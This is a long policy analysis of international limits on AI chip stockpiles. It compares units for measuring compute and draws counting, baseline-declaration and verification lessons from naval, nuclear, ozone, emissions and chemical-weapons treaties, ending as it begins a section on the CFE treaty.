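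Desktop AI machines are harder to classify. Nvidia sells them for AI work but not for data centres, so a test based on data-centre marketing would treat them like gaming cards. They suit a small office, and a company with many small offices could accumulate a lot of them. Scher and colleagues propose that governments make reasonable efforts to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent, partly to catch people building clusters from loose chips.

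A marketing test is also weak because the maker decides how to market the chip. The export rule partly addresses this by capping its exemption at 4,800, but a fixed cap covers more consumer products as they get faster. For consumer chips above the cap, the Bureau of Industry and Security created a lighter procedure: an exporter to China notifies the government in advance and waits up to 25 days for an objection.

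Routers, network security devices and DNA sequencers can contain powerful chips, but the bureau does not treat them as general-purpose computers, so its controls on computers don't apply to them. The bureau refused an exporter's request for a similar exemption for ordinary computers that contained only one controlled chip, because companies could then have evaded the rules by putting chips inside larger products. A stockpile limit would run the same risk if it exempted whole categories of machine.

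Scher and Thiergart note that some current chips can run models but lack operations needed to train them. They think a highly capable state could probably get around this, for example by sending the missing steps to other chips. It would be safer to count such chips in full until someone has shown that they can't contribute to training.

### Comparing the units

| Unit | How inspectors would check it | How a holder could get round it | Effect of better chips |
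|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | Count them and record serial numbers | Buy faster or larger chips | The same ceiling allows more performance |
| Summed FLOP/s | Count them and look up each model's speed | Use a number format that the limit ignores | Stable until formats change |
| Summed TPP or H100-equivalents | Count them and look up each model's TPP | Add memory or faster links | Stable while speed doubles as bit length halves |
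| Memory capacity | Count them and look up each model's memory | Buy faster chips with the same memory | Allows more speed |
| Memory bandwidth | Count them and look up each model's bandwidth | Buy chips with more speed or capacity | Allows more speed |
| Electrical power | Read meters or look for cooling equipment | Buy efficient chips or keep some in storage | The same ceiling allows more performance every year |

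Power is the only one of these that inspectors could estimate from outside a building, but it is a poor unit for a limit on holdings because a chip in a warehouse uses no electricity. According to Scher and Thiergart, chip performance per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 a year, so a fixed power supply would run about four times as much computing capacity after three years. They also cite a 2024 estimate that more than 80% of the power used by data centres was not used for AI. Power readings would be more useful for checking declarations. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 5,000 H100s draw roughly 6 megawatts, so inspectors would have reason to question a site that declared 5,000 and drew 20 megawatts.

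All the units based on specifications start with a count of chips. Inspectors would identify each chip's model and look up its specifications in an agreed list, so enforcing a limit in H100-equivalents would take them little more work than enforcing a limit on the number of chips. Chips with no reliable public specifications would be harder to assess, especially those a country made for itself, since its government would gain by understating their speed.

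Negotiators could adapt a procedure from the 2026 American export rule. An independent laboratory tests a sample from every shipment to confirm that the chips do not exceed the declared figures. The exporter must also explain any changes to the specifications since the chip's launch. The rule requires the laboratory to have its headquarters in the United States, which China would be very unlikely to accept in a treaty. A joint laboratory, or one on each side, might be acceptable.

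Adding up performance also removes one incentive to redesign chips. Export controls apply to each chip separately, so a buyer could avoid the original limit by buying a larger number of weaker chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security responded in 2023 with a limit on performance density, which is a chip's TPP relative to its size. Under a limit on total TPP, a holder would gain nothing by splitting one large chip into four small ones, unless the small ones fell below the minimum for counting. If that minimum were a TPP of 1,600, the lowest figure in the 2023 rule, the holder would need ten uncounted chips to match one H100, and links to make them work together.

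Makers could still design chips that perform well on measures a limit leaves out. The 2026 rule prevents this by covering only products that were already on sale in the United States when it came out. AMD's MI325X has a TPP of 20,800, just under the limit of 21,000, but nobody can now design a chip to qualify in the same way. A long-lasting treaty could not exclude new products so easily, and its parties would have to review the unit of measurement as designs changed.

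H100-equivalents based on TPP seem to be the best main unit, with total memory as a second limit. How strict each limit should be depends on which danger the parties have in mind, so it cannot be determined from chip specifications alone. Processing speed and fast links between chips matter most if the parties fear the training of a more capable model, while memory and its bandwidth matter more if they fear large numbers of copies of an existing model. Scher and Thiergart focus on training, but they expect that running existing models will at times be a substantial risk in itself.

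## What arms treaties show about counting rules

A stockpile limit needs counting rules as well as a unit. These are agreed rules for when a chip starts to count, whose total it counts towards, and when it stops counting. Negotiators have written similar rules for warships and nuclear missiles. In each of the four agreements below, the parties counted a proxy for military power, and the rule left them some way to gain an advantage without breaking it.

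### Battleships by the ton

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the fleets of the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy. Its main ceiling was on the total tonnage of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). The text in ibiblio's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922) sets long-run limits of 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. Tonnage put ships of different sizes on one scale, as H100-equivalents do for chips, and it roughly tracked a ship's cost and strength. It excluded fuel, so navies that sailed long distances weren't penalised for carrying more.

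The negotiators set totals and also listed by name the 70 ships that the five powers could keep. The Americans, British and Japanese had to dispose of all their other capital ships, including unfinished ones. The American scrapping list, in a copy from the National Library of New Zealand, begins with the 20-year-old *Maine* and includes the *Washington*, *South Dakota* and *Indiana*, whose ages it gives as 0.

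A navy could replace a ship only 20 years after its completion, and with a few exceptions no navy could start a new capital ship until November 1931. In refits, navies could add up to 3,000 tons per ship for protection against aircraft and submarines, but most could not fit bigger guns. These rules limited how much navies could improve their fleets within the same tonnage.

Japan accepted three-fifths of the American total, which is relevant to whether China would accept a lower ceiling than the United States. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* explains that Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who led the Japanese delegation, saw an advantage in making the Americans shrink their fleet. The Americans and British also agreed not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands. But Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would withdraw, and the treaty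 ended two years later.

The biggest gap in the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty was in cruisers. A warship that was neither a capital ship nor an aircraft carrier could not exceed 10,000 tons or carry guns larger than 8 inches, but a navy could have as many of them as it liked. All five navies built cruisers at or near these limits, and in 1930 the London Naval Treaty capped the total cruiser tonnage of the United States, Britain and Japan. A chip agreement would invite the same response if it capped total holdings of data-centre chips but limited only the speed, not the number, of smaller chips.

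Countries could also build aircraft carriers. According to the U.S. Navy's history of the treaty, they had mostly filled their battleship allowances but had most of their carrier allowances left, and each could convert two capital ships into large carriers. The United States converted two battlecruiser hulls into the *Lexington* and the *Saratoga*.

### Launchers, then warheads by type

In the SALT I Interim Agreement of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of missile launchers for five years. A launcher was a silo for a land-based missile or a launch tube on a submarine. The commentary in Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement* (2021) lists 1,054 land-based launchers for the United States and an estimated 1,618 for the Soviet Union, including those under construction. The agreement capped submarine tubes at 710 for the United States and 950 for the Soviet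 Union. Each side had to dismantle an older launcher for every tube it added beyond its existing 656 or 740.

The United States and the Soviet Union counted launchers because each had to check the other from a distance, using satellites and other intelligence. *Interim Agreement* (Federation of American Scientists, 1972) does not provide for inspectors, but it bans each side from interfering with the other's surveillance or deliberately hiding launchers from it. Silos are large and don't move, so each side could count them from satellite images. The Americans wanted to ban mobile land-based launchers, partly because their numbers would be hard to verify, but dropped the proposal to get an agreement.

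SALT I limited missile launchers but not warheads, which satellites cannot count inside a missile. The Americans were already fitting several warheads to one missile before they signed. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), a repost of American briefing notes from May 1972, mentions multiple warheads for the Poseidon missile as the only active American submarine-missile programme when the talks began. The growth in warheads therefore started before SALT I, which left both sides free to continue it. Warhead numbers then rose steeply while the launcher ceilings stayed the same. A Poseidon could carry ten or more warheads, and the Soviets deployed their own multiple-warhead missiles from the mid-1970s.

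Negotiators assigned a status or a number to each type of weapon. SALT II, which was signed in 1979 but never entered into force, had a clause of this kind. If either side had tested a launcher with a multiple-warhead missile, all launchers of that type counted as multiple-warhead launchers (Law Insider, *Agreed Statement*).

START I, signed in 1991, went further and assigned each missile type a fixed number of warheads. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that the parties did not directly count the warheads on each missile. A missile of a type assigned three warheads counted as three even if it carried only one. Inspectors only had to confirm that a missile carried no more than its assigned number, and neither side could lower its total by claiming that some of its missiles were partly empty.

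START I also treated nearly every launcher as loaded until its owner had eliminated it. *Deployed and Non-Deployed Launchers* (2010), from the US State Department's Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation, lists some strange results. Empty silos for the retired Peacekeeper missile still counted as deployed. So did 96 tubes on four submarines that the Navy had converted to other uses, though the tubes could no longer hold the missiles they were counted as holding. Two missiles side by side in the same bunker could fall into different categories.

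These rules overcounted missiles, but START I undercounted some bombers. It counted each bomber not equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles as one warhead, however many bombs it could carry. The American B-2, for example, can carry 16.

### New START and its expiry

The drafters of New START, signed in 2010, replaced most of these assumptions with actual numbers. The text in NTI's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* has three ceilings for each side:

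- 700 deployed missiles and bombers
- 1,550 warheads on them
- 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not

New START counted the warheads actually on each deployed missile, but it counted each deployed bomber as one warhead. Neither country normally keeps nuclear weapons on its bombers, so an actual count would have been close to zero, while counting each bomber's full capacity would have exaggerated the threat. But a B-52 can carry up to 20 nuclear cruise missiles, so the rule could leave many weapons uncounted. New Paradigms Forum's *The “New START” Agreement* argued that, because of this rule, the treaty might not reduce deployed warheads at all. The Federation of American Scientists (2010) pointed out that the treaty did not require either side to destroy any warheads.

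Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) cites expert estimates that each side has roughly 4,000 warheads, with about 1,700 deployed. The deployed figure is higher than the limit of 1,550 that both governments said they were observing. The bomber rule probably explains most of the difference, since experts usually count the weapons stored at bomber bases.

The United States met the limits largely through changes it could undo. Il Giornale's *Gli Usa rialzano lo scudo atomico* reports that 400 Minuteman III missiles carried one warhead each, though they could carry more, and that 30 of the 76 B-52s carried only conventional weapons. The Navy had closed four of the 24 tubes on each of its 14 Ohio-class submarines. Reopening all 56 tubes would make room for up to 448 warheads, at eight per missile.

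New START expired on 5 February 2026. Inspections had stopped in 2020 because of Covid and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023 while promising to respect the limits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). Putin had offered to keep the limits for another year if the United States did too. Trump instead called for a new treaty, and wants China included.

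It isn't clear whether the two sides reached any informal agreement. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. But *Trump urges new nuclear treaty after Russia agreement ends* (Tandon, 2026) reports that the White House spokeswoman replied "Not to my knowledge" when reporters asked whether the two governments had agreed to keep to the old terms. Both accounts may be accurate, because a promise to do nothing drastic is weaker than a promise to keep the limits.

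The American changes started to look temporary within days. Semafor's *US weighs expanding its nuclear weapons arsenal* (2026) says the Navy had begun putting more missiles on some submarines. 張's *雷根後首位 川普擬擴張核武軍備* (2026), relaying a New York Times story, says only that the United States intended to reopen the closed tubes. The Air Force said it was ready to add warheads to its Minuteman missiles and return all its B-52s to nuclear duty if ordered. Il Giornale describes the bomber work as fairly modest, mainly wiring and switches. Russia said it was no longer bound by the limits, though Il Giornale reports that Russia decided to stay within the old warhead ceiling.

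Six months later the two governments were still not discussing a replacement, according to a source quoted in Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). At their summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump, Xi and Putin promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that they set no date for it and announced no arms control talks. China still rejects three-way reductions because its arsenal is much smaller than the American and Russian ones.

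### Four rules that could work for chips

Attribution by type is the easiest of these rules to copy, since a limit based on rated performance already needs an agreed list of chip models. Each chip would count in full even if its owner had slowed it down or switched part of it off, because software can reverse both changes. A version permanently weakened by its maker would need its own entry in the list and some visible difference from the full-speed version. New START similarly required that inspectors be able to tell nuclear bombers from conventional ones of the same type.

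A counting rule can also treat a sealed container as full. Under New START, a missile canister counted as containing a missile once it first left the plant where it was loaded. A sealed server built for eight chips could likewise count as eight chips unless its owner opened it for inspection. This would save inspectors much work, and owners would accept it as long as nearly all their servers were full.

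Separate ceilings for deployed and stored items allow owners to do maintenance but not to build up a large reserve. Under New START, when an American submarine went in for an overhaul, its missiles came out and stopped counting towards the limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers, but its launch tubes still counted towards the limit of 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers. The State Department says the higher limit was meant to restrict how fast a party could break out of the treaty. The treaty didn't limit spare missiles, but the Arms Control Association considers that gap less important because the treaty capped launchers and the parties had banned systems designed for rapid reloading.

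For chips, the equivalent of a launcher is a server slot with power, cooling and a network connection. Capping slots but not stored chips would be risky, because a company can install new servers much faster than a navy can build a submarine. A chip agreement would therefore need to cap stored chips directly.

Exemptions for testing and display are harmless if they are small and capped. New START allowed each side ten test bombers, and a canister on static display did not count as containing a missile. SALT I was vaguer, and the parties promised only that there would be no "significant increase" in test and training launchers. The Washington treaty classed existing carriers as experimental, which let navies replace them early, but they still counted towards total carrier tonnage. For chips, the exemptions might cover engineering samples and the units a laboratory needs to check specifications.

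The Japanese battleship *Hiei* shows how such an exemption can go wrong. The London treaty (*International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, NavWeaps) let Japan keep it as a training ship if the navy first reduced its fighting capacity. After leaving the treaty system, Japan rebuilt it as a battleship, and it fought in the Second World War. Chips should therefore be exempt only if their owner could not easily return them to service, or if there are too few of them to matter.

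The last rule is that an item counts until an inspector certifies its elimination. Without this rule, a holder could describe working chips as broken and keep them in a warehouse. Scher and colleagues apply it to broken and surplus chips in their draft. Under START I, the rule could make totals look absurd, but it should inflate chip counts only slightly. If 5% of a holder's 100,000 chips fail each year and certification takes three months, about 1,250 dead chips, or 1.25% of its holdings, will count at any one time.

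### One inventory under two sets of rules

Suppose a country's companies own 110,000 H100s, and no foreign company has any chips there. The table applies two possible counting rules. The narrow rule covers only working chips installed in the country, and is modelled on New START's ceiling for deployed weapons. The broad rule counts a chip from the time it leaves the factory until an inspector certifies its destruction, wherever its owner keeps it.

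| Status of the chips | Number | Narrow rule | Broad rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running at home | 80,000 | 80,000 | 80,000 |
| Boxed spares | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| In transit to the owner | 6,000 | 0 | 6,000 |
| Broken, awaiting return to the maker | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Owned at home, installed abroad | 12,000 | 0 | 12,000 |
| Total | 110,000 | 80,000 | 110,000 |

The country has 80,000 chips under the narrow rule and 110,000 under the broad one, which is 37.5% more. With a ceiling of 100,000, it could add 20,000 running chips under the narrow rule but would have to eliminate 10,000 under the broad one. If the 14.3 million H100-equivalents of the five largest American owners were divided in the same proportions, the two totals would differ by 3.9 million, more than three times the estimated holdings of all Chinese companies.

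Setting separate ceilings for installed chips and all chips would give a third result. New START's total limit of 800 is one-seventh higher than its deployed limit of 700. In the same ratio, a ceiling of 100,000 installed chips would go with one of about 114,000 for all chips. The country would meet both, because it has 92,000 chips installed at home and abroad and 110,000 in total.

The case for counting boxed spares is strongest, since a technician can install one in minutes if a slot is free. Chips in transit are nearly as usable, but someone has to be responsible for them. Under New START, a new missile counted once it left the factory, and transit between facilities could take no more than 30 days. A new AI chip may pass through a packaging plant, a server maker and a distributor before its owner receives it, so each handover would need to be recorded in a register. Without a time limit,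 a holder could list chips as "in transit" indefinitely.

When a broken chip goes back to the maker, its replacement may arrive before anyone has certified the broken one as dead. The Washington treaty handled the same overlap with warships by letting a navy complete a new ship first. The navy then had six months to make the old ship unfit for war and 18 months to finish scrapping it. Weeks would be enough for a chip. The parties would also have to avoid counting a broken chip twice. If inspectors treated every server as full, they would count the 2,000 broken chips once in their return boxes and again in the chips' empty slots, raising the broad total to 112,000.

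Chips located outside their owner's country are the hardest to assign to a national total, because the owner's country and the host country might both count them, or neither might. New START mostly avoided this problem by banning the parties from basing the weapons it limited outside their own territory. A similar ban on chips would be very disruptive, because cloud companies have data centres all over the world. Counting chips by owner would still leave unclear who controls those held through subsidiaries.

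The SALT I negotiators also argued about weapons outside the two countries' own forces. The Soviets claimed a right to more submarines if America's NATO allies built more, and the Americans rejected the claim. China could make a similar demand about chips in countries allied with the United States, especially if Americans could rent them.

The broad rule, with a short allowance for replacements, seems better for a limit on holdings. The narrow rule measures current activity more closely, but a holder could comply with it by unplugging chips or sending them abroad.

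### Where the comparison with missiles fails

Missiles were few enough that inspectors could learn where each one was supposed to be and then check a sample. New START allowed the United States and Russia 1,400 deployed missiles and bombers between them. The five largest chip designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips by the end of 2025, or some 14,000 for each of those weapons, so small errors in a chip register could add up to enough chips to fill a large data centre.

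Chips are also small enough to keep inside buildings, where satellites cannot count them. Under SALT I, satellites could verify the number of silos without anyone entering the other country. A chip limit therefore needs inspectors from the beginning, and inspections can stop, as they did for the last six years of New START. Serial numbers would help, as they did for missiles, but only for chips that inspectors could find.

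Private ownership makes it harder for inspectors to get access. The American and Soviet governments owned their missiles and could order their forces to open a site. Most AI chips belong to companies, which have customers' data and trade secrets to protect and can challenge an inspection in court. Private ownership may help in one respect, though. A company that kept a large reserve of chips in boxes, where a narrow rule wouldn't count them, would lose money because idle chips earn nothing. A government preparing to break the agreement would probably accept that loss.

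Chips also go out of date much faster than warships or missiles. A minimum replacement age of 20 years was tolerable for battleships, but a chip that old would use about 12,000 times as much electricity as a new one for the same work, if performance per watt improves at the rate Scher and Thiergart report. Even a five-year minimum would raise costs considerably. A limit on total performance would reduce the need for such a rule, because a holder that bought faster chips would have to give up some old ones.

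## Baseline declarations and chips held before a limit

Counting rules set how much each chip counts for, but the parties must also decide how to treat chips that companies already own. Grandfathering lets a holder keep what it lawfully had before a limit took effect. A treaty that allows this needs a baseline declaration, in which each holder lists its inventory at the start, and an allowance that sets how much each holder may keep.

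### Four ways to treat existing chips

Suppose one holder has 5 million H100-equivalents, which is Epoch AI's estimate for Google, and another has 1 million, slightly less than all Chinese companies have together. As before, assume that 5% of chips fail or go out of service each year.

The mildest rule is a freeze, under which both holders keep their total computing capacity and may replace chips that break. If they replace old chips with faster ones, they end up with fewer chips and lower electricity bills but the same capacity.

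A stricter version lets holders keep their chips but bars replacements. Holders don't have to destroy working chips, and the stock shrinks as chips fail, to 77% of its original size after five years and 60% after ten. The burden depends on the age of the chips, so a holder that bought most of its chips last year would do better than one that bought early. Holders would also have a reason to keep old chips running long after doing so stopped making commercial sense.

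Governments that need to act quickly could cut every holder's stockpile by the same percentage. With a 40% cut, a holder with 5 million chips would give up 2 million and a holder with 1 million would give up 400,000, leaving the ratio between them at five to one.

The last option is a single ceiling for everyone. A ceiling of 1.8 million chips would allow the two holders the same combined total as the 40% cut, but the larger one would have to give up 3.2 million while the smaller one could add 800,000. If the ceiling were 500,000, the larger holder would lose 90% of its chips and the smaller one would lose half.

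| Rule | Larger holder (millions) | Smaller holder (millions) | Working chips to eliminate (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze, replacements allowed | 5.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Keep, no replacements (after five years) | 3.9 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 40% cut for everyone | 3.0 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| One ceiling of 1.8 million | 1.8 | 1.0, could rise to 1.8 | 3.2 |

These rules also give holders different reasons to lie. Under a freeze, a holder gains by overstating its stockpile, because each extra chip it declares raises its allowance by one. Under a common ceiling, overstating gains nothing, but the larger holder has a reason to hide chips so that it doesn't have to give them up.

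A percentage cut rewards a holder for either overstating or understating its stock. Suppose the larger holder adds 100,000 dead chips to its list. Its baseline rises from 5 million to 5.1 million, and its allowance from 3 million to 3.06 million. It hands in the dead chips first and keeps 60,000 more working chips than it should. If it instead leaves 100,000 working chips off the list, its allowance falls by 60,000, but it keeps the hidden 100,000, so it ends up with 40,000 more than it should.

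### The reference date

Unless a limit sets a common ceiling, each holder's allowance depends on how many chips it had on a chosen date. The choice of date can matter more than the size of the cut. At the growth rate Li of Epoch AI estimated, a factor of 2.6 a year, a holder with 5 million H100-equivalents when the treaty was signed would have had 1.9 million a year earlier and would have 13 million a year later. If the treaty took effect a year after signature and used that later date as the baseline, a 40% cut would still allow the holder 7.8 million, 56% more than it had at signature.

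New START entered into force ten months after it was signed, and SALT II never did. Using the date of signature as the baseline excludes chips acquired after signing, but not those acquired during negotiations. Negotiations between governments are rarely secret, and a company can place orders while they go on. The Soviet Union moved large amounts of equipment out of the area covered by the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe before signing it.

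Only a baseline date that has already passed keeps everyone from adjusting their holdings in advance. But inspectors would have to rely on old records instead of a physical count, and companies that expanded after that date would have to give up chips they bought legally. Because the market is growing so fast, those could be most of the chips they own.

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is good evidence for setting baselines at a past date. Its original limits on CFCs, the gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, were percentages of each country's 1986 production and consumption: 100% from mid-1989, 80% from mid-1993 and 50% from mid-1998. Diplomats signed the protocol in September 1987, so no manufacturer could raise its country's 1986 baseline by producing more. Each government had three months after joining to report its 1986 figures,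 and could send its best estimate if it had no data.

Even so, the negotiators made an exception for plants that were under construction or contract before the signing, if the country's laws had already provided for them. This accommodated the Soviet Union's five-year plan. Chip buyers would ask for a similar exemption, since they order hardware well in advance and would have half-finished data centres waiting for it. At current growth rates, an exemption for outstanding orders could be larger than the baseline.

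Developing countries got a later baseline, their average consumption in 1995–1997. Because that period was still years away, the negotiators capped the baseline at 0.3 kilograms per person. Without such a cap, a future baseline gives parties a reason to expand before it is measured.

Limits on chip stockpiles are only partly comparable to the Montreal Protocol, which restricted the CFCs that countries made and consumed each year but not those already inside people's refrigerators. Governments could calculate a CFC baseline from the records of a few chemical companies, but for chips they would need to know what everyone had already bought and still had.

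The European Union's market in carbon dioxide permits shows the risk of basing a baseline on unchecked figures. In its first phase, from 2005 to 2007, governments gave companies at least 95% of the permits free, mostly according to past emissions. Few governments had verified emissions for individual plants, so they relied heavily on numbers that the companies supplied. When verified figures for 2005 came out in spring 2006, emissions were about 4% lower than the number of permits, and the price of a permit roughly halved within weeks. Some of the surplus came from real cuts in emissions, so its size doesn't show how much companies had exaggerated.

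Most governments also took permits away from plants that closed, which gave owners a reason to keep old ones open. A chip treaty would have the same effect if a holder lost part of its allowance whenever it retired a chip. Some governments based permits for the next phase on more recent emissions, so companies that had cut theirs could expect fewer permits. If the parties to a chip treaty planned to review allowances every few years, they would do better to keep the original reference date than to update it.

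### Two opening inventories

South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and gave the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) an inventory of its nuclear material that October. Inspectors could weigh and sample what was on the list. Showing that the list was complete was harder, because South Africa had been enriching uranium for more than a decade without full inspections.

Inspectors in South Africa reconstructed the history of its enrichment plant. Natural uranium contains 0.7% uranium-235, the kind used in bombs, and enrichment splits the uranium into an enriched product and depleted waste. All the uranium that went into the plant must therefore be in the product, in the waste or lost in the equipment. The inspectors compared years of operating records with the material on hand, interviewed staff and visited sites, including some that South Africa had not declared.

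At first the figures for the pilot enrichment plant did not balance. A small error in the records can create a large discrepancy. For example, if a plant has 1,000 tonnes of waste and the records misstate its uranium-235 content by 0.01 percentage points, 100 kilograms of uranium-235 appear to be missing, about four times the amount the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb.

In March 1993, President de Klerk announced that South Africa had built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The inventory South Africa had given the IAEA listed its nuclear material but not what the material had been used for. The IAEA added weapons specialists to its team and reported that September that it had found no sign the inventory was incomplete. It could say only that the declared amounts were consistent with what the enrichment plant could have produced,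 within the uncertainty of the records. South African officials had already destroyed many of the weapons documents. The agency did not conclude until around 2010 that all nuclear material in the country was in peaceful use.

Unlike South Africa, Syria did not want the inspectors to succeed. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, under threat of American air strikes, and declared 41 facilities at 23 sites, according to Al-Bab's *OPCW chief meets Syrian leader chemical weapons talks* (2025). The declared chemicals left the country in 2014 for destruction, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) confirmed that Syria had dismantled its declared production plants. The inspectors had vouched only for what Syria declared, although some people took this to mean that it had no chemical weapons left.

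An OPCW team began finding gaps in Syria's chemical weapons declaration in 2014. Al-Bab's *Syria escalates non cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021) reports that Syria had amended the declaration 17 times by September 2021 and that 20 issues were still open. The Syrian Network for Human Rights (SNHR) counts 20 amendments and 26 unresolved issues by October 2024. The 26 probably includes issues that had already been resolved, since Global Issues' *UN hails new era of cooperation over Syria’s chemical weapons stockpile* (2025) lists 19 of 26 issues as unresolved in June 2025.

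By then Assad's government had fallen, and the new authorities were giving inspectors full access to sites and people. The inspectors interviewed former weapons experts and collected six samples and more than 6,000 documents, according to Global Issues' *Syria signals renewed cooperation on chemical weapons destruction* (2026). The war with Iran forced them to leave in March 2026, according to Arms Control Association's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*. They returned in May and searched several undeclared locations. They found dozens of chemical weapons that Syria had never declared, according to Arab News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). In its report for that month, the OPCW (2026) still described gaps and inconsistencies in the 2013 declaration.

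Destruction of Syria's declared chemicals began within a year, but the search for undeclared ones has lasted more than twelve years. Outside pressure doesn't seem to be why Syria finally opened the sites. An analyst quoted in Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* says the new government cooperates because it wants sanctions relief, not because enforcement worked.

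### What a chip declaration would contain

The RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction for AI. Verifiers have to check that declarations are correct and, separately, that they are complete. A cheater needs to defeat only one of these checks and will pick the weaker one.

Random sampling can detect false entries in a chip register with few checks. If 1% of the entries are false, an inspector who checks 300 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one, and the required sample is nearly the same whether the register lists 100,000 chips or 10 million. But sampling the register can't reveal chips that were left out of it.

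A useful declaration would contain the five items that Scher and colleagues' draft requires. Each item has its own checks and weakness.

| Item | What inspectors could compare it with | What they might miss |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Makers' specifications, opened servers | Chips with false labels |
| Quantity | Factory output, sales records, power use | Chips resold or supposedly scrapped |
| Serial number | Makers' shipping lists, random samples | Copied numbers |
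| Location | Customs data, site visits | Chips moved between visits |
| Interconnect | Cabling, purchases of network switches | Cables changed afterwards |

Companies may object to handing over such a list. Baker and colleagues consider ownership data much less sensitive than data about use, which would include a developer's models and code. They admit that a list of data centres could help an enemy choose targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

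Inspectors could start with factory output, but they would face a problem like the one with South Africa's uranium. Suppose a factory processes 100,000 wafers, the silicon discs from which chips are cut, and each wafer holds 60 large chips. If 80% of the chips work, the factory has made 4.8 million. If 78% work, it has made 4.68 million. An inspector who knows only the number of wafers cannot tell which figure is right, which leaves 120,000 chips unaccounted for. The factory's own test records would show how many chips worked, if inspectors trusted them. Inspectors would probably trust TSMC's records, but American inspectors would have more doubts about those of Huawei's suppliers.

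Sales records show where the chips went next. Scher and colleagues propose collecting several years of these records from chip designers and from server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. They think even secret government projects will have bought their chips through some traceable channel. Foreign inspectors might see only samples of the records. Financial audits can check them further. A company could forge its accounts, but Baker and colleagues point out that this is harder when employees can safely report it.

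Customs data can help count chips that crossed a border, but smugglers may declare them as something else. Power use is a rougher check. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates that an AI data centre draws about twice as much power as its chips, or 1.4 kilowatts for each 700-watt H100. Scher and Thiergart's figures imply 1.2 kilowatts. A site drawing 140 megawatts could therefore have 100,000 H100s by the first estimate or nearly 117,000 by the second.

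During site visits, inspectors under Scher and Thiergart's scheme would install cameras and check that a random sample of the declared chips is present. Baker and colleagues would also have inspectors check a building's design for hidden rooms, preferably during construction, as nuclear inspectors do. Both groups expect chips already in circulation to be the main difficulty. Millions of them exist, and as far as Scher and Thiergart know, nobody has tracked them centrally.

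The Scher draft's 120-day deadline for registering clusters looks optimistic because, according to an appendix, the search for clusters of 16 to 100 H100-equivalents is expected to take two years. However, most of the computing capacity would be registered long before then.

### What a paper audit would leave unexplained

Epoch AI's ownership estimates, in effect a paper audit by outsiders using public sources, give a rough idea of how many chips inspectors could trace from documents alone. The estimates leave about 17% of the world's H100-equivalents with smaller or unknown owners, though Epoch AI has identified some of these, such as Tesla. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million H100-equivalents, or 5%, unaccounted for.

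A reasonable guess is therefore that a paper audit would leave between 5% and 17% unexplained, and that governments with access to makers' books would get close to the lower figure. If the unexplained chips were spread evenly, 5% would be 250,000 H100-equivalents for the larger holder in the example and 50,000 for the smaller. But nobody hiding chips would spread them evenly, and if the whole million belonged to the smaller holder, it would have twice as many chips as it declared.

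Smuggled chips and chips reported as scrapped could make even the 5% too low. A smuggled chip may have a legitimate owner on paper, such as a company in Malaysia that bought it and no longer has it. A company may also say that it scrapped some chips before the treaty, when nobody was issuing certificates. If a country bought a million H100s and says that 5% of them failed, inspectors have to take its word for 50,000 chips. At half of peak speed, those chips would need about eleven hours to complete the 10^24 FLOP run that Scher and colleagues would ban.

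The parties could refuse to accept past losses without physical evidence, but honest companies would then have to produce evidence for chips they threw away years ago. A more practical rule would allow a fixed percentage for past losses and count any missing chips above that as still in the holder's possession. The percentage would have to be low, since every holder would claim the full allowance.

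Baseline declarations would also need a rule for corrections. Large companies will make honest mistakes in their first declarations, and a government that faces punishment for every amendment has a reason to stick to a false figure. Allowing corrections without penalty for perhaps a year would help, as long as they could not raise the holder's allowance. After that, Baker and colleagues' list of responses to ambiguous findings would apply, starting with a request for clarification and going on to focused investigations, more intrusive checks and temporary shutdowns of the chips in question.

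## What weapons destruction shows about eliminating excess chips

A holder that declares more chips than its ceiling allows has to get rid of the excess, and the other parties need a way to verify that it has. Treaties cover this in a reduction protocol. The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), under which about thirty states eliminated more than 58,000 tanks, guns, aircraft and other weapons, has one of the most detailed. Scher and colleagues leave the equivalent details for chips to an annex they have not written, so the CFE rules are a good place to look for them.

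### The ceilings and the timetable

Sixteen NATO members and six members of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, signed the treaty in Paris on 19 November 1990. They wanted to make a surprise attack in Europe impossible. The *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (UK Foreign Office, 1993) gives both blocs the same ceilings on five categories of weapon between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. It also limits any single country to about a third of the two blocs' combined total, so no country may have more than 13,300 tanks. The table compares the ceilings with each bloc's holdings at signature and five years later.

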